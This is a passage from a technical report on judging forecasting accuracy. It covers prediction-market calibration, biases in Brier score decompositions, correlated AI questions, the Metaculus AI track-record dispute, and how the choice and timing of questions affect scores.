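Calibration also varies with the subject and the time left. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examined 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on the two exchanges up to the end of 2025. The table gives the results for Kalshi. The slopes come from logistic recalibration, so a value above 1 means prices were too close to 50%. The last three columns pool all the time periods and give more weight to larger trades.

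| Subject | Slope, last hour | Slope, 2 days to a week | Slope, over a month | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 0.024 | 0.147 | 0.119 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.74 | 0.000 | 0.063 | 0.185 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.36 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.174 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 0.000 | 0.083 | 0.156 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 0.000 | 0.057 | 0.172 |
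| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.001 | 0.087 | 0.160 |

Prices in political markets had the worst calibration but the best Brier score, because their resolution was far higher than any other subject's. Ignoring the intercept, a political contract priced at 70 cents a few days before closing corresponds to a probability of about 83%. Weather prices were too extreme in the last hour and not extreme enough more than a month ahead. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) warns that pooling different horizons or price ranges can hide opposite errors like these.

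The effective sample is smaller than the number of trades, because thousands of trades in one contract share one outcome and one election can settle many contracts. When Le allowed for this, the standard errors of his slopes grew roughly fiftyfold, and about half of the variation among the slopes was estimation error. The underconfidence in political markets remained after this correction and also appeared on Polymarket, where the average slope was 1.45.

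The two Kalshi studies still disagree about which subjects have the largest bias. Bürgi and colleagues found the strongest favourite–longshot pattern in crypto and no statistically clear slope in politics, almost the reverse of Le's ranking. The studies also selected and weighted prices differently. Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95, where many of the other study's prices lie, and his pooled figures give more weight to large trades. Bürgi and colleagues left out contracts that reset every hour, many of which concern crypto. A correction from either study should be applied only to prices selected and weighted the same way.

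Comparisons between markets and other forecasters are easier to interpret when everyone answers the same questions. In Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, the superforecasters' combined forecasts on central-bank decisions had an average score of 0.102 and Polymarket's prices 0.126, where lower is better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. The scores don't show whether the superforecasters knew more or the prices were just too far from 0% and 100%. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* describes a Vanderbilt University study of 2,500 markets that ranked Polymarket the least accurate exchange, followed by Kalshi. Differences in the questions each exchange lists could affect the ranking.

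None of the large studies has a separate category for AI. The nearest is the "Tech" category used by Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, which contains 4,308 contracts in 1,016 events and only 1.1% of the money spent. Whether its long shots and favourites gained or lost depended on how the researchers weighted the purchases. Correcting an AI price therefore requires an estimate from another subject. For contracts with more than a month left, Le's slopes would convert a price of 20 cents into a probability anywhere from 8% to 21%, depending on which subject's slope is used.

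### A trader's knowledge, wealth and appetite for risk

A long record of prices and outcomes is enough to estimate a market's calibration error and resolution, just as it is for a person who states probabilities. The record doesn't show how much each trader knew, because the size of a bet also depends on wealth and appetite for risk.

Suppose "Yes" costs 40 cents. A trader who believes the chance is q and wants to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth should spend (q − 0.4)/0.6 of that wealth on "Yes". Omar has $1,000 and believes 70%, so he spends half his money. Pia has $2,000 and believes 55%, so she spends a quarter of hers. Quinn has $2,000 and believes 70%, but he dislikes risk and spends only half the amount the formula gives. All three buy $500 worth of "Yes" at 40 cents, so their trades look identical in the exchange's log.

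Real bets may be even less informative. The median transaction on Kalshi is $35, and Bürgi and colleagues think it very unlikely that such small stakes follow this formula. Also, one person can trade from several accounts on Polymarket, and several people can share an account.

Profits are also an uncertain guide to what traders know. On the average Kalshi contract, takers lost 31% and makers lost 10%, partly because makers got better prices and paid no fees. A taker could therefore know as much about the event as a maker and still do worse. Profits also depend on luck. The Jerusalem Post describes a study of Polymarket traders in which only 12% of the biggest winners did better than a benchmark based on 10,000 simulations of their trades with random outcomes. About 60% of the apparently lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events, while 44% of the accounts that the researchers classified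 as skilled in one sample were still skilled in another. But this skill at making money includes finding good prices and choosing how much to stake. To measure a trader's calibration and discrimination, an exchange would also have to ask for a probability with each order and score it.

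## Few questions with a common cause: how far an AI record can be trusted

Murphy's formula compares each stated probability with the share of those events that happened. With few questions, that share can be a poor estimate of how likely the events were. A forecaster's record on AI often holds only a few dozen settled questions, and many of them depend on how fast AI as a whole is improving. Both the small number of questions and their common cause can make a forecaster look more or less informed than they are.

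### Calibration error from chance alone

Suppose Rosa says 70% on ten questions, and each event really has a 70% chance. There is only a 27% chance that exactly seven of them will happen. Otherwise, Murphy's formula gives her some calibration error, although she has made no mistake.

The average size of this error follows from the variance of a proportion. If a group contains n independent events with probability p, the share f that happens has a variance of p(1 − p)/n around p. This is also the expected value of the squared gap (p − f)². The group's weight is n/N, where N is the total number of questions, so the group adds

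(n/N) × p(1 − p)/n = p(1 − p)/N

to the expected calibration error. The size of the group cancels out. Adding up K groups gives

expected calibration error = K × average p(1 − p)/N.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 64 questions in 10 groups and an average p(1 − p) of 0.2 will therefore show a calibration error of about 10 × 0.2/64 = 0.031 by chance. That is larger than the 0.0225 error of Cleo, who said 95% about events that happened 80% of the time. Reducing the chance error to 0.005 would take 400 questions.

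### Resolution from chance alone

Chance also creates resolution. Suppose Sam knows nothing about 64 questions, each an even bet, and gives each one a probability within half a percentage point of 50%. If he uses K different probabilities, they sort the questions into K groups. The share of events that happen will differ between groups by chance, and the formula will count those differences as resolution. This resolution will average (K − 1) × 0.25/64. The multiplier is K − 1 rather than K because the formula compares the groups with a base rate taken from the same 64 outcomes.

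| Different probabilities Sam uses | Expected calibration error | Expected resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.035 |
| 32 | 0.125 | 0.121 |
| 64 | 0.250 | 0.246 |

With ten probabilities, Sam appears to have almost as much resolution as Eva, who had 0.04 and could actually tell likely events from unlikely ones. In the last row, every forecast is a different number, so each group contains one question and its frequency is either 0 or 1. This gives any forecaster the highest possible resolution, equal to the uncertainty term, and makes the calibration error equal to the whole Brier score.

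Sam's Brier score is about 0.25 in every row, because chance adds nearly the same amount to two terms, one of which is added to the score and the other subtracted. Luck still affects the total score, but splitting it into terms introduces a bias that the total doesn't have.

Using fewer, wider groups reduces this bias but hides real distinctions. Suppose a forecaster says 60% on ten questions, of which six happen, and 80% on another ten, of which eight happen. Her Brier score is 0.20. If an analyst puts all 20 questions in one group with an average forecast of 70%, the calibration error and resolution are both zero and the uncertainty term is 0.21, so the three terms no longer add up to her score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe proposed two extra terms in 2008 to account for the gap, one for how much the forecasts vary within each group and one for whether that variation tracks the outcomes.

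### Correcting the bias

Ferro and Fricker (2012) showed that the standard calculation overestimates calibration error and underestimates the uncertainty term, while resolution can be wrong in either direction. Their correction estimates the chance error from the observed frequencies and subtracts it. For each group of more than one question, it takes

f(1 − f) × n/(n − 1),

adds up the results and divides by N.

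Eva had two groups of ten, with frequencies of 70% and 30%. Each gives 0.21 × 10/9 = 0.233, and dividing the sum by 20 gives 0.023. Subtracting this lowers her calibration error from 0.040 to 0.017, so more than half of it may have been chance. Her resolution falls from 0.040 to 0.030 after the same subtraction and a further small adjustment for the base rate.

The same adjustment raises the uncertainty term from 0.250 to 0.263, although the true value can't exceed 0.25. The corrected calibration error can also be negative. Ferro and Fricker proved that no decomposition can remove the bias completely, and the correction has no effect on groups with only one question.

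Random variation is a larger problem than bias. In *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, Siegert simulated 100 records of 250 forecasts each, with a true calibration error of 0.034. The standard estimate was 0.003 too high on average, but its standard deviation across records was 0.012. Correcting the bias hardly changed the standard deviation, which would be about twice as large with 64 questions. A calibration error published without a margin of error is therefore hard to interpret. Siegert gives formulas for the margin, but they assume that the questions are independent.

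In *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* (2011), Bröcker warns that the decomposition makes the score a forecaster could reach through recalibration look better than it is. For example, the forecaster with 64 questions in 10 groups is perfectly calibrated, so recalibration cannot improve her expected Brier score of 0.20. Replacing her probabilities with the observed frequencies appears to improve it to 0.169, because the frequencies fit the chance variation in those 64 outcomes. On new questions, those frequencies would differ from the true probabilities, and her expected score would worsen to 0.231.

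### Testing whether two forecasters differ

*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) develops tests of whether two forecasters differ in calibration or discrimination by more than chance would produce. The tests recalibrate each forecaster with a straight line instead of group frequencies, because flexible methods are more likely to fit noise. A line has only an intercept and a slope, so the calibrated forecaster with 64 questions would show a miscalibration of roughly 2 × 0.2/64 = 0.006, instead of the 0.031 given by group frequencies. But a line can correct only simple errors such as ordinary overconfidence, not errors that change direction more than once along the scale.

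Miscalibration can't be negative, which complicates the tests. If its true value is zero, the estimate can err only upwards, whereas if the true value is well above zero, the estimate can err in both directions and, in a large sample, follows a normal distribution. An analyst testing whether two forecasters are equally miscalibrated can't tell in advance which case applies. Dimitriadis and Puke therefore report a difference only if the data are inconsistent both with zero miscalibration for each forecaster and with an equal, positive amount for each, which makes the tests cautious.

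They compared two surveys of expected US inflation over 154 quarters, one of professional forecasters and one of ordinary consumers. The professionals had a better average score, but the gap could easily be chance (p = 0.284). The two groups had similar calibration, but the professionals had significantly better discrimination (p = 0.037). The researchers couldn't rule out that the consumers had no discrimination at all. In this case, splitting the score revealed a difference in knowledge that the total had obscured.

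Another of their applications shows how easily a calibration test can reward an uninformative forecast. Banks estimate the daily loss that they should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 3,617 trading days, a simple method based on the worst losses of the previous 250 days appeared the best calibrated of five, but it had the weakest discrimination and the worst overall score. Forecasts that hardly vary are easier to keep calibrated than those that respond to news.

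Dimitriadis and Puke tested their methods on simulated records of 500 observations. Few people have made that many forecasts about AI, so a small AI record will often fail to show a real difference between two forecasters.

### The dispute over Metaculus's AI questions

Metaculus combines its users' predictions into a median, the Community Prediction. A first look in 2021 at its record on AI covered 41 yes-or-no questions about whether a development would occur by a given date. It used the crowd's forecast taken a quarter of the way through each question's life. The crowd scored 0.2027, and the expected score for the same forecasts, if perfectly calibrated, was 0.2032, so there was almost no net overconfidence.

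That agreement doesn't rule out directional bias. The difference between the actual and the expected score is the average of

(outcome − p)(1 − 2p).

If all the forecasts are too high, those above 50% make the actual score worse than expected and those below 50% make it better, so the two effects can cancel. The crowd's forecasts implied that about 17.5 of the 41 developments would happen, but only 11 did, so the forecasts were about 16 percentage points too high on average. Forecasting the base rate of 27% on every question would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the crowd.

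In March 2023, Vasco Grilo reported in *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* that the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.126 across all topics but 0.237 on questions in the category "artificial intelligence". He described the second score as close to random, since always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. His comparison with the base rate is more telling. About 36.5% of the AI events had happened, so forecasting 36.5% every time would have scored 0.232. The Community Prediction scored 0.237 on Metaculus's own page and 0.230 by Grilo's calculation.

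Grilo also looked for features of questions that were associated with poor accuracy. He calculated 17 correlations for 33 AI questions, and one was statistically significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce.

Metaculus replied in May 2023 with *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*. It rejected the claim that the crowd was "near chance", its own phrase for Grilo's conclusion. Metaculus widened the search to four AI categories, which gave 64 settled yes-or-no questions, and the crowd scored 0.207 on these. It then simulated outcomes for the 64 questions, treating the crowd's average forecast on each as the true probability. A crowd that was perfectly calibrated in this sense would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Metaculus claimed only that there were too few data to show that the crowd wasn't perfectly calibrated.

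The simulation supports that modest claim. Metaculus went further and argued that if the data can't reject perfect calibration, nobody can conclude that the crowd was near chance. This doesn't follow, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know nothing beyond the base rate. Someone who says 29% on every question, when 29% of the events happen, gets a Brier score of 0.206 with a resolution of zero.

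Metaculus also compared the crowd with two weak baselines, always forecasting 50% and picking probabilities at random, the second of which scores 0.33 on average. Neither takes into account that most of the proposed developments don't happen on time. If the 64 questions had the same base rate as Grilo's, forecasting that rate every time would have scored 0.232, and the crowd's lead would be 0.025. If the crowd's forecasts were typically 20 points from the base rate, that lead would have a standard error of about 0.024, so the result is promising but could be due to chance.

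Grilo's conclusion has the same weakness. On his questions the crowd had no visible advantage over the base rate, but with only 33 questions, chance could easily have hidden a real lead of 0.03. His comparison with other topics is hard to interpret because questions on those topics may have been easier. Metaculus suspected that AI questions were harder than most. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a review mainly of numerical forecasts, Prieto (2023) accepted Metaculus's finding that the crowd had beaten chance.

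The best evidence that Metaculus's users knew something comes from the Metaculus Prediction, which combines their forecasts by giving more weight to people with good records and extremizing the result. It scored 0.168 on Grilo's set and 0.182 on the 64 questions, where the median forecast scored 0.207. Both methods drew on the same users and questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap. Some of the gain may come from better calibration, but 0.182 is also well below the 0.232 from forecasting the assumed base rate on every question. Neither side published a split into calibration error and resolution, and with forecasts sorted into ten groups, chance would have added about 0.03 to each.

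These counts cover only questions that had settled by the spring of 2023, so the dispute is about an early part of the record. They leave out later questions, such as Metaculus's question about AI and the programming olympiad, which settled at a date in 2025. The counts shouldn't be used to judge how well the crowd forecasts AI now.

### How many independent questions an AI record contains

All the calculations so far assume that the questions' outcomes are independent, but outcomes of questions about AI are often linked. If a new training method makes models much better at reasoning, questions about mathematics, programming and science tests may all settle yes in the same year, while if progress stalls, most of them will settle no.

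Suppose n outcomes each have variance v, and any two of them have a correlation of r. Their average then has a variance of

(v/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

Independent outcomes would have a variance of v/n, so the n linked questions are worth only

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. With 64 questions and a correlation of 0.1, it is 64/7.3, or about 9.

| Correlation | Effective size of 64 questions | Effective size of 640 questions |
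|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 640 |
| 0.02 | 28 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Adding more questions of the same kind soon stops helping, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r. Adding forecasters doesn't help with this problem. The 64 Metaculus questions drew 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people, but all those forecasts were scored against only 64 outcomes.

The relevant correlation is between errors (outcomes minus forecasts). If a forecaster anticipates a surge in progress, the outcomes may move together without her errors doing so. The average correlation of 0.12 in the Good Judgment data is between forecasts on different questions, so we can't directly use it in this formula. Even a small correlation between errors matters, but nobody can measure it well from one short AI record.

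In the 2021 count, 11 events happened, while the crowd's forecasts implied 17.5. If the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated crowd would see 11 or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and the result would look like good evidence that the crowd expected too much progress. With a correlation of 0.1 between questions, the standard deviation of the count more than doubles, and the probability rises to roughly 18%. The crowd may have been biased, but a year or two of unexpectedly slow progress would explain the result equally well.

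Correlation also affects Metaculus's simulation, which treated the 64 questions as independent. Correlated outcomes make the total score vary more, so a calibrated crowd would score worse than 0.207 more often than in the simulation. With a correlation of 0.1 and nearly all forecasts below 50%, this could happen as often as 40% of the time. That makes it even harder to show that the crowd was miscalibrated, and harder to show that it beat the base rate.

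### Thirty per cent on twenty linked questions

Suppose Tara forecasts twenty AI milestones for the coming year. She thinks there is a 25% chance of fast progress, in which case each milestone has a 90% chance of happening. Otherwise each has a 10% chance. She says

0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%

on every question. Suppose also that she is exactly right about all these chances.

If progress is fast, about 18 of the milestones happen, and Tara's Brier score is 0.45 and her calibration error is 0.36. An analyst who treated the questions as independent would calculate that a calibrated forecaster sees 18 or more successes about once in 27 million records, and conclude that Tara badly underestimated AI. But she had given fast progress a one in four chance.

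If progress is slow, about two milestones happen and she scores 0.13. The same analyst would now suspect her of expecting too much progress, since if the milestones were independent and each had a 30% chance, two or fewer would happen only about 4% of the time. The analyst expects about six milestones to happen if a forecaster is calibrated, but that doesn't occur in either case. Tara's calibration would show only over many such years, about a quarter of them fast.

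The same problem affects rankings. Suppose Uma says 60% on all twenty questions. In a fast year, which happens one year in four, she scores 0.18 and easily beats Tara. In a slow year she scores 0.34 and loses. Her expected score is 0.30, compared with 0.21 for Tara, so she is the worse forecaster. A leaderboard drawn up after a period of rapid progress will favour people who expected rapid progress, whether or not they had good reasons.

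A common cause has less effect on comparisons within the set. If Tara had given some milestones 40% and others 20%, a fast year would raise the frequency in both groups, but milestones in the first group could still happen more often. The ROC area would then show that she had ranked them well. The evidence would be weak, though, because 18 successes and two failures give only 36 pairs to compare, while six successes and 14 failures would give 84.

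Forecasts about rare causes are the hardest to judge. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) imagines a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic or another large catastrophe, so that one occurs every 50 years on average. Until one occurs, people who always predict no change have better records than people who correctly say 2%. If 2% is the yearly chance, a twenty-year record would contain no catastrophe about two-thirds of the time. If one catastrophe settled dozens of questions at once, together they would provide only one test of the 2% forecast.

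### Resampling by cluster

Analysts often estimate a margin of error by resampling. They draw questions at random from the record, allowing repeats, until they have a new list of the original length, then recalculate the score. They repeat this thousands of times, and the spread of the results shows how much the score might vary by chance. Drawing questions one at a time treats them as independent, so analysts can instead group related questions into clusters and draw whole clusters.

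Resampling whole clusters works well when a record has many clusters with separate causes. Suppose 64 questions fall into 16 clusters of four, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each cluster and none between them. The effective sample size is 64/(1 + 3 × 0.5), or about 26. Resampling single questions would give a margin of error that is too narrow by a factor of about 1.6. Resampling clusters would roughly correct this without requiring an estimate of the correlation.

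Resampling by cluster fails when all the clusters share a cause. Suppose Tara's twenty milestones come from four fields, with five in each, and progress is fast that year. All five happen in two of the fields, and four of five happen in the other two. In every resample of the four fields, between 80% and 100% of the milestones happen, so Tara's 30% looks impossible. The record contains no slow year, so resampling can't produce one. Treating the whole year as a single cluster accounts for the shared cause, but then every resample is identical and can't provide a margin of error.

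The tests of Dimitriadis and Puke allow for links over time, such as inflation in one quarter resembling inflation in the next, as long as those links fade with time. Twenty AI questions open in the same year have no such separation in time. The inflation sample also stopped at the end of 2020, so it left out the high inflation that followed the pandemic.

Analysts also have to decide which questions belong together. Two questions about the same benchmark clearly do, but a question about a mathematics contest and one about chip exports may or may not. Repeating the calculation with clusters based on the benchmark, the laboratory and the year can show whether the conclusion holds. Resampling does not remove the calibration error that arises by chance, so the analyst still needs few groups or a straight-line correction.

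When the shared cause is the overall pace of AI, the only way to get more independent evidence is to collect forecasts over more periods. Ten yearly sets of twenty questions like Tara's would give 200 outcomes but at most ten tests of whether she judges the chance of a fast year correctly.

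## How the choice and timing of questions change the score

A forecaster's score depends partly on which questions they answered, even if they answered thousands of independent ones. People who forecast AI rarely answer the same questions on the same dates, so a difference between their scores may have nothing to do with skill.

### Rare and common events

Suppose Vera forecasts two lists of 100 questions. Five events on the first list happen and 50 on the second, so the uncertainty terms are 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. She knows only the base rate for the first list, so she says 5% every time and scores 0.0475. On the second list she says 80% for half the questions and 20% for the rest, the events happen at those rates, and she scores 0.16. Her score is more than three times as bad on the second list, even though she knows more about those questions.

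The share of questions that resolve yes also differs between real topics. By Le's count, 24% of weather contracts on Kalshi settled yes, compared with 41% of sports contracts. A forecaster who gave those rates every time would score 0.18 on weather and 0.24 on sports.

The usual correction is a skill score,

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score/reference score),

where the reference is often the score from always stating the base rate. Zero means no better than the reference, and 1 is perfect. Vera's skill scores are 0 on the first list and 0.36 on the second. Merely changing the units doesn't help. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes the Brier Index, a version of the Brier score that runs from 0% to 100%, and notes that it leaves all rankings unchanged.

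Skill scores still depend on the base rate. Suppose Wen has evidence that points the right way 80% of the time on both lists, and he uses it perfectly. On the second list he says 80% or 20%, like Vera, and his skill score is 0.36. On the first list, events are so rare that most of the evidence pointing to "yes" is wrong. His calibrated forecasts there are 17% and 1%, his resolution is only 0.005, and his skill score is 0.10. His ROC area is 0.80 on both lists, so ROC area is better for comparing his evidence across them.

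The reference also needs to fit the topic. If an analyst pools the two lists, the overall base rate is 27.5%. A forecaster who says 5% on every question from the first list and 50% on every question from the second then gets a skill score of 0.25, even if they can't distinguish between questions on the same list.

### Difficulty and the other forecasters

Questions with the same base rate can differ in difficulty. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of sports games, where a correct 80% forecast earns the same score whether the best team played the worst or two evenly matched teams played.

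A simple remedy is to subtract the average score of the other forecasters on the same question. If an upset brings the others an average penalty of 0.50 and Wen a penalty of 0.40, he comes out 0.10 ahead despite a terrible raw score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues explain in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) that this subtraction keeps a proper score proper, since no forecaster can change the others' scores. Dividing by the total of everyone's scores distorts the incentive to forecast honestly, because that total depends on the outcome. The same objection applies to z-scores, a common adjustment listed in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023), because they divide by the spread of scores on a question.

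Relative scores depend on who else took part. Beating a careless crowd by 0.05 may take less skill than matching a group of superforecasters. Item response models, which come from educational testing, deal with this by estimating people's ability and the questions' difficulty together. In a common version, the chance of a right answer is

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak answerers. If a is 1, someone one unit above the difficulty is right 73% of the time and someone one unit below is right 27% of the time.

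Bo and colleagues adapted this to probabilities. They rounded forecasts to six values from 0% to 100%, so that each forecast could receive one of six Brier scores, and modelled the chance of each score. A person's estimated expertise is a weighted total of their Brier scores, with more weight on questions that separate people well. They first fitted the model to forecasts from 241 active Good Judgment forecasters on 157 yes-or-no questions. Expertise estimates from the tournament's first three years predicted fourth-year Brier scores better than average Brier scores from the same three years did.

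The model assumes all the questions require the same kind of expertise, which is doubtful when a list mixes elections with AI benchmarks. It also doesn't separate knowledge from confidence. Because it estimates expertise from Brier scores, a well-informed but overconfident person can get the same estimate as a less informed but well-calibrated one.

### Which forecast counts

Most forecasters can revise their answers, so organisers have to choose which version to score. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event happens on the last. Xavi says 40% for 80 days and 95% for the last 20. Yara says 70% throughout. Averaged over all the days, Xavi scores 0.29 and Yara 0.09. If only the final forecasts count, Xavi scores 0.0025 and Yara 0.09. Yara also does better if organisers score the forecasts held 30 days before the close, but Xavi does better if they use those held 10 days before.

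Brier scores depend on when forecasts are scored. In Metaculus's figures from early 2023, the median forecast scored 0.126 across all topics and 0.237 on AI questions when averaged over each question's life. At settlement, it scored 0.092 and 0.198. Averaging over the whole period is better for judging foresight, because news may have made the answer nearly certain by the time a question closes.

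An item response model can allow for timing directly. In a 2016 version that Bo and colleagues describe, a person's forecast on the probit scale is

b₀ + (b₁ − b₀)e^(−ct) + λθ + error,

where t is the number of days until settlement and c is how quickly the question gets easier. The question's easiness is b₀ far from settlement and b₁ at settlement, and λ is how much expertise matters on it. Suppose an average forecaster would give the right answer 50% long before settlement and 90% at the end, with c = 0.02. The model then expects 57% at 100 days and 76% at 30 days, so a person who answered early isn't penalised for having had less news. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, also took the timing of forecasts into account when they estimated skill from past accuracy.

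### Weighted decompositions in the IARPA tournament

IARPA's tournament averaged the daily scores within each question, then averaged the results across questions. A question open for 200 days therefore counted as much as one open for a week. With J questions, each daily forecast on a question open for n days had a weight of 1/(J × n).

*Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) extends Murphy's and Yates's decompositions to such weights. Murphy's formula keeps its form, except that each group counts in proportion to the total weight of its daily forecasts, and f is the weighted share that came true. In Yates's version, the averages, variance and covariance use the same weights.

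The tournament's questions also had no common meaning for "yes", and some had up to five possible answers. Merkle and Hartman therefore shuffled the answers' labels at random, split the score into components, and averaged each component over many shuffles. On yes-or-no questions, the shuffling brings the base rate to about 50%.

Shuffling changes what resolution means, because knowing that events of this kind are rare now counts as discrimination. Vera's forecasts on her first list become 5% on about half of the questions and 95% on the other half, and both match how often the answer is "yes". Her resolution rises from zero to 0.45² = 0.2025, while her score stays at 0.0475. Shuffling also hides any tendency to expect too much change, because swapping "yes" and "no" reverses the direction of the error on about half of the questions. Labelling each answer as change or no change would keep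 that tendency visible, but it doesn't work for questions about ranges of prices.

Merkle and Hartman compared four forecasting systems on 76 questions, which were open for 118 days on average. The scores below use Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2. The uncertainty term was 0.769 for all four systems.

| System | Score | Calibration error | Resolution | Covariance | Excess variance |
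|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.198 | 0.607 | 0.387 | 0.161 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.149 | 0.597 | 0.472 | 0.199 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.138 | 0.573 | 0.508 | 0.237 |
| 4 | 0.349 | 0.136 | 0.553 | 0.442 | 0.205 |

System 1 had the highest resolution but the worst score. Its high resolution and calibration error may result from small groups rather than from greater knowledge and poor calibration. Each group contains only forecasts with the same probability for every possible answer, so 76 questions produce many small groups, which inflate both terms. Rounding forecasts to the nearest 5 percentage points instead of the nearest 10 raised both by about 0.02. Yates's terms, which don't depend on groups in this way, imply that the best straight-line correction would improve System 1's score by less than 0.01 and leave it in last place.

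Merkle and Hartman favoured System 2. Their 90% interval for its lead over System 3 in resolution runs from 0.003 to 0.050, although System 3 had the higher covariance. Their intervals show only how much the results vary between shuffles of the labels. Each system made 8,968 daily forecasts, but all on the same 76 questions, and the intervals don't show whether System 2 would do better than System 3 on 76 new ones.

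### Accuracy at longer lead times

On PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists log forecasts and judge the outcomes themselves, forecasts seem to get better with longer lead times, when they should get worse. Lead time is the time between a forecast and the question's settlement. The records cover 47,548 forecasts by 1,846 people on 14,033 questions. In the table, overconfidence is how far the forecasts would have to move towards 50% to get the best Brier score.

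| Lead time | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected score if calibrated | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 10.4% |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 10.4% |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 9.3% |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 8.2% |

This is probably because the rows contain different questions. Forecasts on a given question usually improve as settlement approaches, but the long-range questions appear to have been easier, with more of them about events that predictably didn't happen.

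The falling overconfidence is misleading as well. At long lead times, people's forecasts were too high both above and below 50%. This made the high forecasts look overconfident and the low ones underconfident, and the two partly cancelled. A straight-line correction fitted to half of the data turns an 80% forecast into 74% for lead times under a year and 58% for lead times over five years. It turns a 20% forecast into 17% and 6%, respectively. On the other half of the data, the long-range corrections still left noticeable errors, so they indicate the direction of the bias better than its size. The sample is also narrower than it looks, because 76 people made 68% of the forecasts.

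On 798 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the median forecast scored 0.151 with less than a year to go and about 0.168 at longer lead times. Perfectly calibrated forecasts of the same boldness would have scored worse, at 0.172 and about 0.193, so the median forecast was underconfident overall. But here too, events with distant deadlines happened less often than the crowd expected. Market prices also become more underconfident at longer lead times. On Kalshi, Le's average slope across subjects and trade sizes rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead.

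There is much less evidence on AI forecasts. The table compares Metaculus's median forecast with its weighted version, the Metaculus Prediction. The figures date from about the time of the 2023 dispute.

| Time before settlement | All topics: questions | All topics: median | AI: questions | AI: median | AI: Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,710 | 0.092 | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
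| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 |

A year before settlement, the median forecast on AI did slightly worse than a constant 50%, while the Metaculus Prediction did better than it did at settlement. Thirteen questions are too few to establish how accuracy on AI changes with lead time. The rows again contain different questions, so a fairer test would follow the same 13 from a year before settlement until they settle.

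### Choosing questions and joining late

In the first three years of the Good Judgment data, volunteers made no forecast for about 66% of the possible pairs of forecaster and question. Bo and colleagues argue that people tend to choose subjects they know or questions they think are easy, which makes them look more skilled than they are.

The number of questions someone answers is a clue to their skill. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, found that good forecasters tend to answer more questions than bad ones. PredictionBook shows the same pattern, with an average Brier score of 0.245 for the 615 people who made a single forecast and 0.153 for the 76 who made more than 100. Practice doesn't obviously explain this, since the frequent forecasters scored 0.153 on their first 50 forecasts and 0.156 on their last 50, though the later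 questions may have been harder. A model that treats skipped questions as missing at random ignores this link between skill and the number of questions answered.

People also choose when to join. If Xavi had answered only on day 81 and the organisers had averaged his score over just the days he had a forecast, he would have scored 0.0025 instead of 0.29. Comparing him only with people who had forecasts on the same days removes most of that advantage.

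### Early "yes", late "no"

Many AI questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. Such a question can resolve "yes" as soon as the event happens, but it usually can't resolve "no" until the deadline. Merkle and Hartman give the example of a question about military conflict between China and North Korea during 2014, which would stay open until a conflict began or the year ended.

Suppose Zoe gives each of 100 AI milestones a 40% chance of happening within two years. Her 40% is correct, and the events that happen are spread evenly over the two years. A year later she gives 40% to each of 100 new milestones of the same kind, also with a two-year deadline. At the end of the second year, the first list has 40 yes answers and 60 no answers. On the second list, 20 events have happened and 80 questions are still open. Her record therefore shows 60 yes answers among 120 settled questions,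 or 50%. Her forecasts look ten percentage points too low, and her Brier score is 0.26 instead of the 0.24 she would get on complete lists. Her record looked even worse after the first year, because all 20 questions settled by then had been answered yes.

The remedy is to count a question only after its deadline, even if it settled long before. Zoe's first list then shows the correct 40 yes answers out of 100.

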